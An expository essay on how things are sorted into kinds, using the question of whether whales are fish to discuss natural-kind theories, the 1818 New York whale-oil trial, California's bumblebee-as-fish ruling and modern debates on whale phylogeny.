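# Are whales fish? Sorting things by internal structure, by behaviour or by both

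## Three ways of sorting things into kinds

Classification is the grouping of things into categories such as metals, diseases or mammals. Some categories seem to follow divisions that exist whether or not anyone notices them, while others seem only to suit the people who use them. Philosophers have long argued over how to tell the difference. Whales are a standard test case because they share ancestry and anatomy with land mammals but resemble fish in shape and way of life.

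A dolphin (a small toothed whale) can be grouped with a cow or a tuna, depending on what someone wants to know. A vet interested in how animals breathe and feed their young will group it with the cow, since both have lungs and give milk. An engineer interested in how bodies move quickly through water will group it with the tuna, since both are streamlined and drive themselves forward with the tail, though the tuna's beats from side to side and the dolphin's up and down. Neither is mistaken. The vet can predict that a dolphin trapped under water in a net will drown, and the engineer can predict roughly what shape another fast swimmer will have, but each grouping would be a poor basis for the other prediction.

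### Categories, concepts and natural kinds

Many psychologists use "concept" to mean, roughly, the body of knowledge that a person draws on by default to recognise and reason about something, such as dolphins. A category is a concept that people use for sorting. A natural kind is a grouping that reflects how the world is organised and not only the interests of those who use it. Muhammad Ali Khalidi, in *Natural Kinds* (2023), similarly treats categories as part of language and theory, and kinds as part of the world. He wants "natural" to contrast with "arbitrary", and regrets that the word suggests artefacts and social institutions could never qualify.

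Nobody can check directly whether a category matches a kind, so the usual test is projectibility, a notion from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A category is projectible when people can reliably expect what they find true of some members to hold for the others. Beryllium is projectible because if one lump of it melts at 1,560 kelvin, so will the next. "Plants with pink flowers" is not, because people can infer only trivial things from the fact that a plant has pink flowers, such as that it has flowers.

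In Khalidi's more exact version, a category P is projectible relative to a property Q if "this is P" gives good inductive grounds for "this is Q". Grouping the dolphin with the cow is projectible relative to lungs and milk, and grouping it with the tuna is projectible relative to body shape, so the test as it stands does not show which grouping is better.

Projectibility also has a problem. Suppose "grue" applies to things that someone examines before a certain future date and finds green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence supports "all emeralds are grue" as strongly as "all emeralds are green". Khalidi concedes that there may be no way to rule out a whole rival science built on such properties. He sets the puzzle aside and starts from the properties that scientists measure. This seems reasonable, but it means we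 can use projectibility to certify a category only if we already accept some properties as a starting point.

### Structure, interaction, or both

One way to sort things into kinds is by their internal structure. Gold is the element whose atoms have 79 protons. Anything made of such atoms is gold, and nothing else is, however yellow and heavy it may be. Essentialists, who include some of the most influential philosophers of the last half-century, generalized from cases like this. They held that each natural kind has a set of properties that all and only its members share, and that the kind has those properties necessarily. Many added that the properties must be intrinsic and microscopic. Hilary Putnam similarly claimed that water is whatever shares the molecular structure H₂O.

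Essentialism works well for electrons and chemical elements. It works much less well for fruit flies, since biologists know of no genetic sequence that every member of the species has and every other organism lacks. Khalidi objects that essentialism would deny that most of the categories scientists use are kinds, largely because of philosophical intuition.

A second way is to sort things by how they interact with their surroundings. A spider, a pike and a wolf are all predators, and a heart and a bicycle pump are both pumps. Philosophers call such groups functional kinds, and what their members are made of hardly matters. Khalidi's example is the thermostat, which may contain a bimetallic strip, a thermocouple or something else. Someone who knows only that the box on the wall is a thermostat can predict that the heating will come on when the room cools, but almost nothing about the inside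 of the box.

It is fair to worry that members of such a kind may share too little. Ereshefsky and Reydon (2015), in *Scientific kinds*, report the philosopher Elliott Sober's suggestion that predators have too few properties in common to form a real cluster. Other philosophers find it mysterious that things with different internal structures should behave alike, and accept it only where engineering or natural selection has produced the likeness. Khalidi offers Newtonian fluids as a counterexample. At a given temperature and pressure, the viscosity of such a fluid stays the same however hard one pushes on it. Fluids with quite different molecules behave this way without anyone having designed them to.

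The third way sorts things by both structure and interaction, which produces mixed kinds such as genes. A gene is defined partly by its structure, as a stretch of DNA, but Ereshefsky and Reydon point out that molecular biologists also require it to help make some product in the cell. A sequence that counts as a gene in one species can therefore have a counterpart in another species that isn't a gene because it has no such function.

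None of this requires using one scheme for everything. Liquid water and ice are the same substance, and ice and table salt are both solids. Neither kind includes all three samples, yet chemists keep both "water" and "solid". Khalidi calls such kinds crosscutting, meaning that they overlap but neither contains the other. Similarly, a dolphin belongs with a cow when animals are sorted by internal structure, and with a tuna when they are sorted by behaviour.

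### Boyd's clusters and Khalidi's networks

The best-known account of what kinds have in common, whether they rest on structure, interaction or both, comes from the American philosopher Richard Boyd, who proposed in the late 1980s that natural kinds are homeostatic property clusters. Members of a kind tend to share a cluster of properties, but no single property is compulsory. Dogs tend to have four legs, two eyes and one mouth, but a dog that has lost a leg is still a dog. A mechanism keeps the properties together, so finding some of them gives grounds for expecting the rest. For dogs, this mechanism would include common descent, similar development in the womb and similar living conditions.

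Boyd used "mechanism" for almost any process that makes properties repeatedly occur together, including processes entirely outside the members of the kind. Buckner, in *Transitional Gradation in the Mind*, gives the example of harmless animals that look like noxious ones. The way predators learn which prey to avoid may explain the harmless animals' appearance, including why many of them are rather poor copies. So either internal structure or a pattern of interaction can hold a cluster together, and Boyd's theory favours neither.

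Boyd's followers have had the most trouble with the objection that members of a kind vary. Ereshefsky and Reydon observe that the members of a species differ in stable, characteristic ways. Males differ from females, and a caterpillar has little in common with the butterfly it turns into. A theory about shared properties does not seem to account for these differences. Boyd replied that the cluster can include conditional properties, such as "if male and in the first moult, then such-and-such". Ereshefsky and Reydon find this reply unconvincing. Borrowing an example from the philosopher P. D. Magnus, they argue that one can say a female duck would have a green head if she were male, but no biological mechanism supports the claim, and one could say the same of the Eiffel Tower.

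This objection does little damage, because it works against a claim about what a particular female would have been like, and Boyd needs only the generalisation that male mallards have green heads. That generalisation is true, and birdwatchers use it every day. *Informationally-Connected Property Clusters, and Polymorphism* takes the repair further, using information theory to redefine what it is for properties to occur together.

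Khalidi has a different objection to Boyd, which is that many good kinds have no single mechanism behind them. As far as anyone knows, nothing inside an electron produces its charge. Zoologists apply the categories male and female across the animal kingdom, but an embryo's sex depends mainly on chromosomes in humans and often on temperature in many reptiles. Khalidi therefore still defines kinds by their causal relations, but doesn't require a mechanism. His account can be pictured as a diagram in which each property is a point and an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. A natural kind is a point, or a small group of points, with many arrows leading out of it in a pattern that recurs. For beryllium, the point is, to a first approximation, having four protons. Arrows run from there to its melting point, its rigidity and many other properties. These effects also depend on background conditions,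 since a single atom has no melting point. Boyd's mechanisms are one such pattern among several.

The two men's views are closer than one would expect from the labels. Magnus, in *NK≠HPC*, argues that the popular version of Boyd's theory is not quite Boyd's own, and in his last paper on the subject Boyd denied that all natural kinds are homeostatic clusters. He cared more that categories should fit the causal structure of the world.

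Ereshefsky and Reydon think even that is too much to ask, and cite how microbiologists sort bacteria. In the most popular method, microbiologists build a family tree from a genetic marker, then group strains whose DNA matches to at least 70 per cent in a laboratory test, and then check as many visible traits as practicable. They do not consider causes, and aim for a stable set of groups that different laboratories can identify in the same way. Khalidi, following the philosopher Olivier Lemeire, replies that the scheme is a convenience, that scientists who use it call it "arbitrary", and that it was never a guide to real kinds.

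The reply is fair for bacteria, but it creates a problem for Khalidi's method, which takes scientific practice as the (fallible) guide to what kinds there are. If every classification that isn't based on causes is dropped from the evidence, practice can no longer count against the causal theory. The reply therefore needs independent signs that the users themselves regard their scheme as makeshift, which Lemeire supplies for bacteria.

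### Ancestry and the vocabulary of family trees

Ancestry does not fit neatly into any of the three ways of sorting, because it is a fact about an animal's past rather than its internal structure or present behaviour. It leaves traces in the genome and anatomy, however, so in practice it tends to correlate with internal structure. Five animals are enough to explain the precise terms biologists use for ancestry.

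```
──┬── shark
  └──┬── trout
     └──┬── lungfish
        └──┬── cow
           └── dolphin
```

Each fork marks a common ancestor whose descendants split into separate lines. The line that led to sharks split off first and the line that led to trout next. The tuna would sit beside the trout. The lungfish, a freshwater fish that can breathe air, shares a more recent ancestor with the cow than with the trout.

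A clade is a common ancestor and all its descendants. The cow and the dolphin form a clade together with their common ancestor and everything else descended from it. The larger group that starts one fork earlier and includes the lungfish is also a clade. A paraphyletic group is a common ancestor and only some of its descendants. "Fish" in the everyday sense is paraphyletic because it includes the shark, the trout and the lungfish but leaves out the cow and the dolphin, which descend from the same ancestor. Any clade that includes all the fish therefore also includes the cow.

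A polyphyletic group draws its members from separate branches and leaves out their common ancestor. Swimming mammals are an example, since dolphins, seals and manatees share an ancestor that lived on land. The last common ancestor of trout and dolphins was a fish that swam, but dolphins did not get their way of swimming from it. Their more recent ancestors walked, and their flippers and flukes evolved later. This is convergent evolution, in which unrelated lineages that face similar conditions separately evolve similar traits. The traits can be chemical as well as anatomical. Khalidi mentions Arctic cod and the notothenioid fish of the Antarctic, which both make antifreeze proteins to survive in icy water but use different genes to make them.

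The tree brings out a second objection to Boyd, and to my mind a heavier one than the ducks.

Ereshefsky and Reydon point out that the two main schools of biological taxonomy sort organisms by their branch on the tree of life. Separate lineages are different species however alike their members look, so a population that has only just split off may count as a new species while its members still resemble their relatives in nearly every respect. Boyd, who defined kinds by shared properties and the mechanisms behind them, would have to put such animals in the same kind. A defender of Boyd could reply that a recent split is a vague case and that taxonomists should wait until differences build up. Ereshefsky and Reydon answer that such a defender misunderstands what taxonomists are trying to do, which is to map the tree's branches.

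### What a grouping is for

The disagreement is now as much about the aims of classification as about animals. Brigandt, in *How to Philosophically Tackle Kinds without Talking About 'Natural Kinds'*, doubts that any one theory will cover every kind that scientists use, and proposes studying each kind together with the human aims it serves. One reason is that the world contains far more divisions than anyone could care about, so we need aims to choose which ones are worth naming. The other is that we also need them to choose between several possible boundaries. He includes practical, environmental, ethical and political aims as well as scientific ones, and he would stop using the term "natural kind" because it obscures them.

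Clarke (2025) goes further in *Kind concepts as idealised models*, arguing that data alone never determine the boundaries of a concept. For example, when Socrates died, he probably stopped talking before he stopped thinking, and many of his cells kept working for hours. People choose which moment to call his death.

Khalidi can accept a good deal of this. Finding real divisions is itself an aim, and people who choose to look for a division haven't necessarily invented it. Having an aim also doesn't justify every grouping. Ereshefsky and Reydon, who also allow for different aims, require that the sorting rules promote the stated aim, that observation can test the rules or the ideas behind them, and that the scheme does better than its rivals. A florist may find the group "plants with pink flowers" very useful even if a botanist learns nothing from it.

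Three questions apply to any disputed grouping, such as one that counts whales as fish. The first is what the members have in common, which may be a structure, a way of dealing with their surroundings, an ancestor or only a name. The second is what someone can predict about a thing from knowing that it belongs to the group. The third is who needs the category, and for what purpose.

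## The New York whale-oil trial of 1818

In December 1818 a New York City jury had to decide whether a whale is a fish. A merchant named Samuel Judd stood to lose 75 dollars if it was. The historian D. Graham Burnett wrote a book on the case, *Trying Leviathan* (2007). He told Najafi in *Cutting the World at Its Joints* (2008) that the newspapers wrote about little else for three days, and that the jokes and angry editorials went on for years.

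### The law and the three casks

New York State had recently passed a law to protect buyers from contaminated oil. It required inspectors to gauge, inspect and brand all fish oil sold in the state and, according to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Maurice v. Judd, 1818*, set a penalty of 25 dollars a barrel for failing to comply. James Maurice was the inspector for New York City. Judd had bought three uninspected casks, and when Maurice tried to collect the penalty, Judd answered that the law did not apply. His casks held spermaceti, a waxy oil from the head of the sperm whale, and he argued that a whale was not a fish.

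Both men had some support. The sellers of spermaceti did not want inspection, but Ritvo, in *All the Fish of the Sea*, notes that their customers, who often owned large tanneries, did. Burnett describes the case as a formal test between two powerful groups in the city fighting for dominance.

The Mayor's Court heard the case on 30 and 31 December (some later accounts say it took three days), with the city's Recorder, Richard Riker, presiding. A newspaper notice of the time, reprinted in the Headliners Foundation's *Is the Whale a Fish?* (2018), describes a very crowded court and says the whale was in danger of losing his throne as King of Fishes.

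### What the witnesses appealed to

Judd's chief witness was Samuel Latham Mitchill, a doctor, former US senator and professor of natural history who had published on fishes. He told the court that "a whale is no more a fish than a man", and added that only politicians and lawyers still thought otherwise. His argument was anatomical. Whales, like cows and unlike cod, have lungs and warm blood and produce milk for their young. Anatomists could also point to the flipper, which looks like a fin but has the bones of a hand inside.

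William Sampson, an Irish radical who Burnett thinks was probably the most gifted lawyer in the country, cross-examined him for Maurice. Naturalists agreed that whales were mammals, but Ritvo points out that they had reached this conclusion by different routes. Any two animals are alike in some ways and unlike in others, and the experts disagreed about which traits should count most, such as whether a kangaroo's pouch mattered more than how it moved. Sampson exploited these disagreements as best he could.

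The questioning was fair, but it gave the jury a poor reason to reject Mitchill's conclusion. If naturalists who weigh traits differently all put the whale with the mammals, the classification does not depend much on the weighting. The argument still worked in court. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Whales on trial* repeats Burnett's judgement that the trial turned Mitchill from one of New York's leading intellectuals into a laughingstock.

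One of Maurice's lawyers also warned the jury about deferring to naturalists. If they could say that whales weren't fish, someone might next bring in an orangutan and demand the vote for it, since the new taxonomy put it in the genus *Homo*. Burnett takes this as a thinly veiled reference to New York's debate at the time over whether free black men should vote. The word "mammal" was similarly unwelcome because it grouped people with whales, whereas the older category of quadrupeds had kept people apart from the beasts. These objections weren't about anatomy, but they help to explain why so many people disliked the idea that whales weren't fish.

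The argument from way of life was simpler. Most New Yorkers thought of a fish as an animal that lived entirely in the water, as a whale does. Sampson countered Mitchill's learning with the experience of men who had served on whaleboats, since few naturalists had ever watched a live whale at sea. But the two whalemen who testified contradicted each other. One said that whales were fish as far as he knew, and that people in the industry had always called them fish. The other, Captain Preserved Fish, said that they were not. Princeton Alumni Weekly reports that he reached this view by observing the animals, but Burnett describes the dissenting captain as a proud reader of the encyclopedia, so his reading may also have influenced him.

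Whalemen knew a great deal about whales, but mainly about the outer eight inches, where the blubber is. They had names for many parts of the surface and marked on their drawings where to cut. In the 1820s and 1830s American whalers generally used the word "whale" only for species they could sell, which would have baffled Mitchill. A man might write in his journal that he had seen plenty of finbacks and sulphur-bottoms but no whales, although a sulphur-bottom is a blue whale, the largest animal there is. Whalers could not sell blue whales because they were too big and too fast to kill.

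Merchants also testified, describing how people made, used and classified oils. Maurice's lawyers offered evidence that people commonly understood "fish oil" to include whale oil. Judd had oil dealers on his side, whose daily work involved telling oils apart. This testimony bore most directly on the legal question, because the statute dealt with the contents of barrels rather than animals.

Finally, Maurice's lawyers cited Genesis, which divides animals into those of the sea, the air and the land, a scheme that groups whales with fish. Ritvo notes that this division still had some influence on naturalists, so it was not only a layman's argument. However, it adds little to the argument from way of life, since both sort animals by where they live.

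Burnett (2009) argues that each of these groups had a plausible account of what a whale was, and that the account suited the group's occupation. During cross-examination, a lawyer asked a scientific witness who had mentioned fishermen, artisans and men of science whether he had ever thought of consulting the much larger class of people who were none of these. The views of this larger class are the hardest to recover, and they may not have been uniform. One collection of curiosities in the city filed its whale bones and a ten-pound hairball from a hog under "miscellaneous".

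### The verdict and the new law

The jury took 15 minutes to find for Maurice. Judd asked for a new trial. Riker knew that the legislature was considering a new fish-oil bill, so he put off his decision until he could see the result. The new act limited inspection to fish liver oil. Riker reasoned that this implicitly confirmed that the old law had covered whale oil, and he refused the new trial.

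Maurice gained little from his victory. He resigned as inspector because the post was no longer worth having without whale oil. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly, the whale-oil magnates had lobbied for the change. They got most of what they wanted, although they had not won the argument about whales.

### Aristotle, Linnaeus and the whale

The view that whales are not fish is older than the discovery that they descend from land mammals. Mitchill's opinion was already old at the time of the trial, which took place 41 years before Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*.

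Aristotle had separated whales from fish in the fourth century BC. In his *History of Animals* he divided the animals with red blood into several large groups, including one for fishes and another for cetaceans (whales, dolphins and porpoises). He observed that a dolphin has a lung and a blowhole but no gills, and that it soon suffocates if caught in a net. It also bears live young and feeds them milk. He knew that many sharks bear live young too, so he did not rely on live birth alone, and he classed sharks as fishes. He also kept dolphins separate from the four-footed animals that bear live young. Dolphins puzzled him because they breathe air like a land animal but live and feed in the water.

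Later naturalists often went back to sorting by habitat, and whales regularly appear in sixteenth-century books on fishes. In the 1690s the English naturalist John Ray still listed whales as fishes, though he remarked that the two have almost nothing in common except where they live, their outward shape, their hairless skin and the way they swim.

Carl Linnaeus, the Swedish naturalist who founded the modern system of naming species, also classed whales as fish at first. In the first edition of his *Systema Naturae* (1735), they are an order of fish with horizontal tails. In the tenth edition (1758), he moved them into a new class, Mammalia, whose members have warm blood, lungs and a four-chambered heart, and suckle their young. He did this without a theory of common descent. Burnett writes that over the same period naturalists stopped relying mainly on outward traits and began to classify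 animals by the arrangement of their bones and organs. Whales and bats were prime examples of the new method because their outward appearance is so misleading about their internal structure.

Naturalists could separate whales from fish without knowing their ancestry, because the internal traits of mammals occurred together. An animal that gave milk also had lungs and a four-chambered heart, and, if it was a whale, finger bones inside its flippers. A century before anyone could correctly explain this pattern, "mammal" was already projectible, meaning that finding some of these traits in a new animal was good reason to expect the others.

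A weaker version of the claim about ancestry is still defensible: common descent gives a good reason, which neither Linnaeus nor Mitchill had, to trust the internal traits as a guide to the rest of the anatomy. Streamlining, fins and a powerful tail also tend to occur together, and before Darwin a naturalist could say only that the internal traits formed a larger and more useful group. Common descent explained why whales have both groups of traits, since they inherited the internal ones and developed their fish-like shape through convergent evolution.

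The conclusion that whales are not fish also depended partly on Linnaeus's system, which puts each animal in exactly one class. Once whales were classed as mammals, they could not be fish as well. Anatomy showed that whales belong with cows, but it did not by itself rule out grouping them with tuna in some other scheme.

Herman Melville treated the question playfully in *Moby-Dick* (1851). The literary scholar Cyrus Patell, in a reply to Burnett, points out that Melville's narrator, Ishmael, knows the anatomy. He cites Linnaeus on lungs and warm blood, and puts the reasons to two whaling friends, one of whom suggests that they are humbug. He then defines a whale as "a spouting fish with a horizontal tail". Although Ishmael calls the whale a fish, his definition does a good job of picking out the cetaceans, the group Linnaeus called Cete, by two marks that are visible from a boat. A whale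 spouts because it breathes air, and its tail lies flat because its spine bends up and down, as a galloping horse's does.

### Was the jury wrong?

The verdict was wrong by the zoological standards of 1818. Naturalists had settled that whales were mammals and not fish, and the jurors had heard nothing that should have changed an anatomist's mind. By Burnett's account, Sampson told the jurors that in a democracy courts make facts, and that no man of science may exempt his own facts from cross-examination. Cross-examination is a good way to test whether a witness is reliable, but a jury's verdict cannot change a whale's anatomy.

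The jurors, though, had to decide only what "fish oil" meant in a New York statute, not how zoologists should classify whales. There is a respectable case that they got it right. Legislators write mostly in ordinary language, and people ordinarily called whales fish. They spoke of the whale fishery, and reports of returning ships gave the catch as a number of fish. Dupré argues in *Are Whales Fish?* that whales really were fish until educated people stopped calling them fish. Even if he is wrong, the legislature may well have used the word in a sense that included whales. This reading also fits the purpose of the law, since buyers needed protection from contaminated oil whether or not it came from a whale.

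The English philosopher William Whewell took this side a few decades later, when he wrote about the language of science. He thought that someone discussing the whale's internal structure should not call it a fish, but that someone discussing the whale fishery may, since what matters there is that whales live in the water and men catch them much as they catch fish. He said an intelligent judge would at once reject a plea that laws about fish do not apply to whales.

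John Stuart Mill quoted the passage in his *System of Logic* and accepted that each classification was good for its own purpose. He added that anyone studying things for general knowledge, rather than for a particular practical end, should group them by the traits that do most to make members of a group like one another and unlike everything else. Only such groups, he thought, were fully natural. Burnett goes further and reads Mill as wanting everyday and scientific usage to converge eventually. Whewell was happy to let whalers and scientists keep their own usage.

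The case for Judd rests on the whole phrase "fish oil" rather than the word "fish". A tomato is a fruit, but someone who orders fruit juice will be surprised to get tomato juice. Similarly, "fish oil" could have been the name of a particular product, whether or not people thought whales were fish. Shapiro, in a review of *Trying Leviathan*, says that the legislature acted because of alleged adulteration of fish liver oil, then an important commodity. If so, the law was not meant to deal with spermaceti. Courts have also traditionally read penal laws narrowly and given the defendant the benefit of real doubt, which would have helped Judd.

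Riker's inference from the new act is weaker than it looks. A legislature may narrow a law because the old one was too broad, as he supposed, but it may also rewrite a law to correct a court's misreading. And if the whale-oil magnates lobbied for the new wording, it is evidence of their influence on the legislature after the trial rather than of what the legislature originally meant.

The quick verdict does not show that the answer was obvious. The historian Benjamin Cohen, who also replied to Burnett, stresses that the oil men who testified on Mitchill's side were "not really New Yorkers". Whaling was a New England business, and a New York jury may have enjoyed ruling against it. On the surviving evidence, the jurors' reading of "fish" was reasonable, but their reading of "fish oil" was doubtful. Much of the argument was about whales' lungs and milk, which could not have settled either point.

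### Bumblebees under California's fish law

A California court faced a similar but easier question in 2022, because the legislature had defined "fish". Conservation groups had asked the state to protect four species of bumblebee under its Endangered Species Act. The act covers native birds, mammals, fish, amphibians, reptiles and plants, and does not list insects. But the general definition of "fish" in the state's Fish and Game Code includes molluscs, crustaceans, amphibians and invertebrates, and bumblebees are invertebrates.

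Almond growers and other farming groups sued, and won in the trial court. They argued that the definition was meant for creatures that live in water, and that the act would not need to list amphibians separately if "fish" already included them. In *Almond Alliance of California v. Fish and Game Commission*, the Court of Appeal ruled against them. It conceded that people ordinarily take "fish" to mean aquatic animals, but held that the legislature had given the word a broader technical meaning. Its best evidence was that the state had protected the Trinity bristle snail, which lives on land, as early as 1980, and the legislature had kept that protection when it rewrote the act a few years later. Since the legal definition of "fish" could include a land snail, it could also include a bee.

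The New York statute did not define "fish", so the lawyers could argue over whose usage should count. In California, ordinary usage and zoology agreed, but the legal definition overrode both. Someone who knows that an animal is a "fish" under the California code can infer that the state has the power to protect it, but not that it has gills or fins or lives in water.

The California Supreme Court declined to review the decision that September. In a short statement, Chief Justice Tani Cantil-Sakauye worried that some people would take the refusal to mean that the court had found bumblebees to be fish. She noted that the legislature was free to change the wording.

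## Fish, island bears and killer whales in biology today

Biologists now place whales among the even-toed hoofed mammals, and they recognise no formal group called "fish". Some philosophers think biologists corrected a mistake when they stopped classing whales as fish, others think English speakers merely changed how they use the word "fish", and at least one thinks everyone should stop using the category.

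### Whales among the hoofed mammals

"Fish" is paraphyletic, so making it a clade means adding the amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, including whales and humans. The biologist Bret Weinstein favours this. In an exchange of letters in the journal Inference (2016), he wrote that children who learn at school that they, bats and whales are all fish will "grow smarter, faster", because they will have learned something true about descent. Another contributor to Inference would apply the rule about clades only to official biological names and let everyday names cover whatever people like, which is close to what happens now.

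Andrew Brower, the biologist whose letter Weinstein was answering, stressed that nobody observes a common ancestor. Biologists infer one from new traits that some species share and their more distant relatives lack. A single trait can mislead them, since birds and mammals became warm-blooded separately and snakes lost their legs, so they look for many traits that support the same grouping. Weinstein replied that names should change only once all the valid methods agree, and gave whales as an example.

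The methods gave different results at first. For decades many palaeontologists thought that whales descended from the mesonychians, extinct hoofed meat-eaters with teeth like those of early whales. In the 1990s geneticists placed whales inside the even-toed ungulates, the group that includes camels, pigs, cows and hippopotamuses. Some of their best evidence came from short stretches of DNA that copy themselves into new places in the genome. A copy can land in any of a vast number of places and rarely comes out cleanly, so two species with the same copy in the same place almost certainly inherited it from a common ancestor. Whales and hippopotamuses share several copies that cows, pigs and camels lack.

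```
──┬── camel
  └──┬── pig
     └──┬── cow
        └──┬── hippopotamus
           └── dolphin
```

The fossils followed in 2001, when two teams described ankle bones from whales that lived in what is now Pakistan nearly 50 million years ago. Among living mammals, only even-toed ungulates have a main ankle bone shaped like a pulley at both ends, and the early whales had one too. One of them, *Pakicetus*, was about the size of a wolf and walked on four legs, but it had the thickened ear bone by which palaeontologists recognise whales. By about 40 million years ago, some whales lived entirely in the sea and had only tiny hind legs. Most palaeontologists now attribute the similarity between the teeth of mesonychians and early whales to convergent evolution.

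The tree shows that a cow is more closely related to a dolphin than to a pig, so "even-toed ungulates", as zoologists used the term for more than a century, was a paraphyletic group, just as "fish" is. Zoologists fixed this by adding whales to the group, although whales have no hooves. They could have done the same with "fish" by adding the land vertebrates, but they stopped using it as a formal name instead. The trees were compatible with either solution for both groups.

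### Dupré's mammalian fish

Dupré argues that biologists were never in a position to correct people who called whales fish. He notes that "whale" and "fish" are ordinary words, which his four-year-old son could use perfectly well. "Whale" does not match any biological group. Most people apply it by size, to the larger cetaceans and not to dolphins or porpoises, although dolphins are more closely related to sperm whales than sperm whales are to blue whales. The killer whale is a dolphin by descent, but people call it a whale because it grows up to nine metres long.

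Dupré thinks "fish" is no more scientific. Dictionaries offer a supposedly scientific definition of a fish as a cold-blooded vertebrate with gills. But some tuna keep their bodies up to 20 degrees warmer than their surroundings, and one African lungfish gets only a tenth of its oxygen through its gills. Dupré doubts that its descendants would stop being fish if they lost their gills. He concludes that the definition is an attempt to make an everyday word sound technical.

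If "fish" is not a scientific word, scientists could not have discovered that whales are not fish. They did discover that whales are mammals, but this rules out whales being fish only if no mammal is a fish, and nobody discovered that. Teachers could have told children that whales are mammalian fish, and the children would still have learned that whales are warm-blooded and suckle their young. They might also have learned that "fish", unlike "mammal", is a loose term for perhaps any vertebrate that lives in water. Dupré similarly sees no reason to deny that Australia's marsupial mice are mice just because they are only distantly related to other mice.

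Dupré nonetheless accepts that whales are not fish today. He argued in an earlier paper that they were, but changed his mind because almost all educated speakers now refuse to call a whale a fish, and he thinks this evidence is decisive for an everyday word. He believes people changed their usage for a bad reason, deferring to a discovery that nobody had made, but the change still took effect.

Taylor (2019), in *Whales, fish and Alaskan bears*, points out that the lack of a good definition of "fish" proves little, since biologists have largely given up essentialism. Warm-blooded tuna don't discredit the category "fish", just as snakes, which have no legs, don't discredit "tetrapod", the name for four-limbed vertebrates and their descendants. A better reason to think that biologists have no category of fish is that the group is paraphyletic. Dupré's conclusion that biologists had no category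 with which to correct anyone still follows from this.

Keeping whales as "mammalian fish" would also have made "fish" a worse basis for prediction. If a fish is any vertebrate that lives in water, then sea turtles are fish too, and fish resemble one another partly because of convergent evolution, as trees do. Someone who hears that an unfamiliar animal is a fish can currently expect it to have gills, but could not if whales and turtles counted. The people who took whales out improved the category in this respect, even if they thought they were obeying zoologists.

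Dupré's appeal to usage is less straightforward than he makes it look. He suspects that most people, if pressed, would say that scientists had found out what fish are. If so, they intend to use the word as scientists do, but scientists have no category "fish". Dupré therefore has to go by which animals people call fish and ignore the reasons they would give. Lexicographers work this way, and it seems right for a word whose use is this settled.

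### Taylor against the category of fish

Taylor objects to treating the question as a contest between science and ordinary speech, because naturalists and ordinary speakers both used to count whales as fish. That gives four classifications to assess, an older and a modern one for each group.

Taylor assesses classifications by what their users want them for. A school photographer sorts children by height and the school cook sorts them by diet, and neither system is better. Taylor doesn't accept every grouping, however. A classification must serve its intended purpose, and no rival may serve that purpose better. Astrologers count the Sun and Moon as planets to predict people's lives, and this classification fails because it doesn't help them do so. Doctors usually sort cancers by the organ where they begin, which helps with treatment. But if sorting tumours by their molecular profile helps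 more, doctors should prefer that for treatment.

In biology, the alternative to "fish" is a system of clades. A biologist tracing how the mammalian forelimb changed would get an incomplete picture from a group that left out bats, and "fish" leaves out land vertebrates in the same way. Fish may share inherited genes that limit how their bodies can vary, but land vertebrates inherited those genes too. Fish also don't all face the same conditions, since they live in many habitats and have different predators and prey. Taylor finds no biological purpose for which "fish" is the best category. He accepts that biologists do not classify whales as fish, but thinks it would be a mistake to say that they classify whales as *not* fish, just as it would be a mistake to say that physicists, who have no category of beautiful paintings, have ruled that *The Last Supper* isn't one.

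Taylor thinks modern speakers stopped calling whales fish to agree with a scientific discovery. This failed, because there was no such discovery. The old whalers' category also failed, because whalers hunted only whales and had no use for a category that included herring. He concludes that biologists and everyone else should reject "fish" as a category.

Taylor's conclusion about everyday speech seems to me much too hasty. He considers only one purpose for each group of speakers, but "fish" has others. The smallest clade that includes both sharks and trout also includes cows, so membership in it is not enough to predict whether an animal has gills. Someone who knows that an animal is a fish can expect it to have gills and fins, and to die if left on the deck of a boat. An angler or an aquarium keeper needs such predictions, and "fish" supports them better than the clade does, so it meets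 both of Taylor's conditions. A physiologist who studies gills might want the category for the same reason, so even his conclusion about biology is less secure than it looks.

The argument about whalers must be wrong, since it would also show that a sheep farmer has no use for the word "mammal". People can use a broad category to apply what they know about other animals to the one they deal with. Modern speakers may also have had a more modest aim than Taylor supposes. If they wanted their usage to reflect how different a whale's internal structure is from a cod's, they succeeded.

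### A discovery or a change of meaning?

According to a view that goes back to Putnam and the American philosopher Saul Kripke, scientists did discover that whales are not fish. Speakers attach a word such as "fish" to some samples, and the word then refers to whatever has the same underlying nature. Scientists later find out what that nature is. Anyone who had applied the word to something with a different nature was wrong all along, even if nobody could have known it.

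LaPorte (2004), in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, accepts that samples help to fix what a word refers to. Biologists name a new species by choosing a specimen, sometimes only a piece of fossil skeleton, and applying the name to whatever species that specimen belongs to. But he argues that samples don't settle everything, because research often turns up several groups that the word could refer to, and scientists then choose one. In his view, scientists made "whales are mammals, not fish" true by refining a vague word, rather than discovering that it was true.

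The choice has limits. In a review with the same title as LaPorte's book *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, Levy explains that on LaPorte's view scientists could have ruled that whales are fish, that they are not, or that "fish" does not name a natural kind, but could not correctly have ruled that whales are rodents. Egg-laying animals such as the platypus raised a similar question about "mammal", and the earlier use of the word did not determine the answer.

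A thought experiment shows how a choice of this kind can go unnoticed. Martí and Ramírez-Ludeña (2020), in *On Whales and Fish*, take it from the philosopher Henry Jackman. On an isolated island only birds fly, and the islanders call them "aves". If an islander first sees an aeroplane in the air, she will call it an ave and, when it lands, conclude that some aves are not alive. If she first sees it parked, she will say it is not an ave and, when it takes off, conclude that things other than aves can fly. Either way, the islanders will think they have kept the word's old meaning.

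The history of "even-toed ungulates" supports LaPorte, because zoologists faced with two paraphyletic groups enlarged one and dropped the other. *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, also finds that such changes follow no consistent policy. The reviewer says experts "decided and persuaded the general public" that whales are not fish, and doubts that anyone would gain from being told that birds are dinosaurs.

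LaPorte's claim that the word "fish" was vague is harder to defend. If it had been vague about whales, people should have hesitated to call them fish, as they may hesitate to say whether a virus is alive. But most New Yorkers in 1818 did not hesitate. For them, as Dupré says, "whales are fish" seems to have been plainly true, rather than neither true nor false. The word was more plausibly vague for naturalists such as John Ray, who listed whales as fishes but saw how little the two had in common.

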